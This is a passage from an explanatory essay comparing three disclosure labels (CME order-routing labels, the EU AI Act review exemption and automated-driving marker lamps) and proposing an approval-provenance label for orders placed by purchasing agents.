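Even so, there is a reasonable case for the exemption. If an editor has rewritten half of an article, labeling it like raw machine output would mislead readers about how much human work went into it. The second condition also gives readers someone to hold responsible. A publisher that has to answer for a false accusation has a reason to check the article, even if no regulator ever asks about the review. The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). That is far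 more than CME's summary fines, but it deters little if false claims of review are hard to detect.

### Lamps on self-driving cars

Some cars label automated driving with turquoise exterior lamps, which light up while the car is driving itself and are visible to everyone nearby. In December 2023 Mercedes-Benz announced that California and Nevada had allowed it to use such lamps with its Drive Pilot system. California's permission covered test cars for two years, and Nevada's covered production cars from the 2026 model year. The states allowed one manufacturer to use the lamps but didn't require all manufacturers to, so other drivers couldn't assume that a human was driving a car without them.

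The lamp has an advantage over the other two labels because the car's own system switches it on. The driver doesn't have to remember to declare anything and doesn't choose what to claim. A false signal would take a fault or deliberate tampering.

But a lit lamp doesn't show whether the driver is paying attention. Drive Pilot lets drivers look away from the road if they take over when the car alerts them, so the lamp looks the same whether they are watching a film or the traffic. An unlit lamp doesn't show attention either, since people who drive themselves also get distracted.

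We also don't know how much other drivers would react. Fuest, Feierle and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Marking Automated Vehicles on Human Drivers on Highways* (2020), with 40 people in a driving simulator. Participants met an automated car, sometimes marked and sometimes not, at roadworks, in a traffic jam and during a lane change. The marking changed neither their ratings of the car's behaviour nor measures such as how closely they followed it.

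One explanation the study offers is that people could recognise the car anyway because it obeyed the traffic rules so strictly. The study also covered only a single session with 40 people, who were encountering such a car for the first time. It therefore can't rule out that drivers would start cutting in front of marked cars after learning over several months that these cars always give way. A dishonest supplier might similarly take advantage of an agent that discloses that nobody is supervising it.

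### What each label describes

| | CME order label | EU review exemption | Automated-driving lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | How the order reached the exchange | Whether published AI text needs a disclosure | Whether the car is driving itself |
| Who sets it | The trader's software | The publisher | The car |
| Who sees it | The exchange and regulators | Readers, who see only whether there is a disclosure | Everyone nearby |
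| Who can check it | The clearing firm and the exchange | National authorities | The manufacturer and vehicle regulators |
| Cost of a false label | A warning or a fine of $1,000 to $10,000, more in serious cases | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Possibly the manufacturer's permission to use the lamps |
| Event or attention? | An event | A claim of review, which may or may not involve attention | A state of the car |

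The order label and the lamp are easier to check than the EU exemption because they don't depend on whether a person was paying attention. Engineers can compare a lamp with the car's internal data, and an exchange can compare a label with the time and route of an order. The EU exemption comes closer to what readers care about, whether somebody competent looked at the text, and so it is the easiest of the three to satisfy with a token review.

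A marketplace for purchasing agents could use a label that records how each order was approved. The approval gate, rather than the agent, would fill in one of a few values, such as "within a standing limit", "passed an automated check" or "approved by a named person before sending". The supplier would see the value, and the marketplace would keep the records and check a sample. This would settle how to label an order that a program drafts and a person clicks to send, which the futures exchanges leave unclear. The marketplace should leave "carefully reviewed" off the list, because the gate can't measure how carefully someone reviewed an order.
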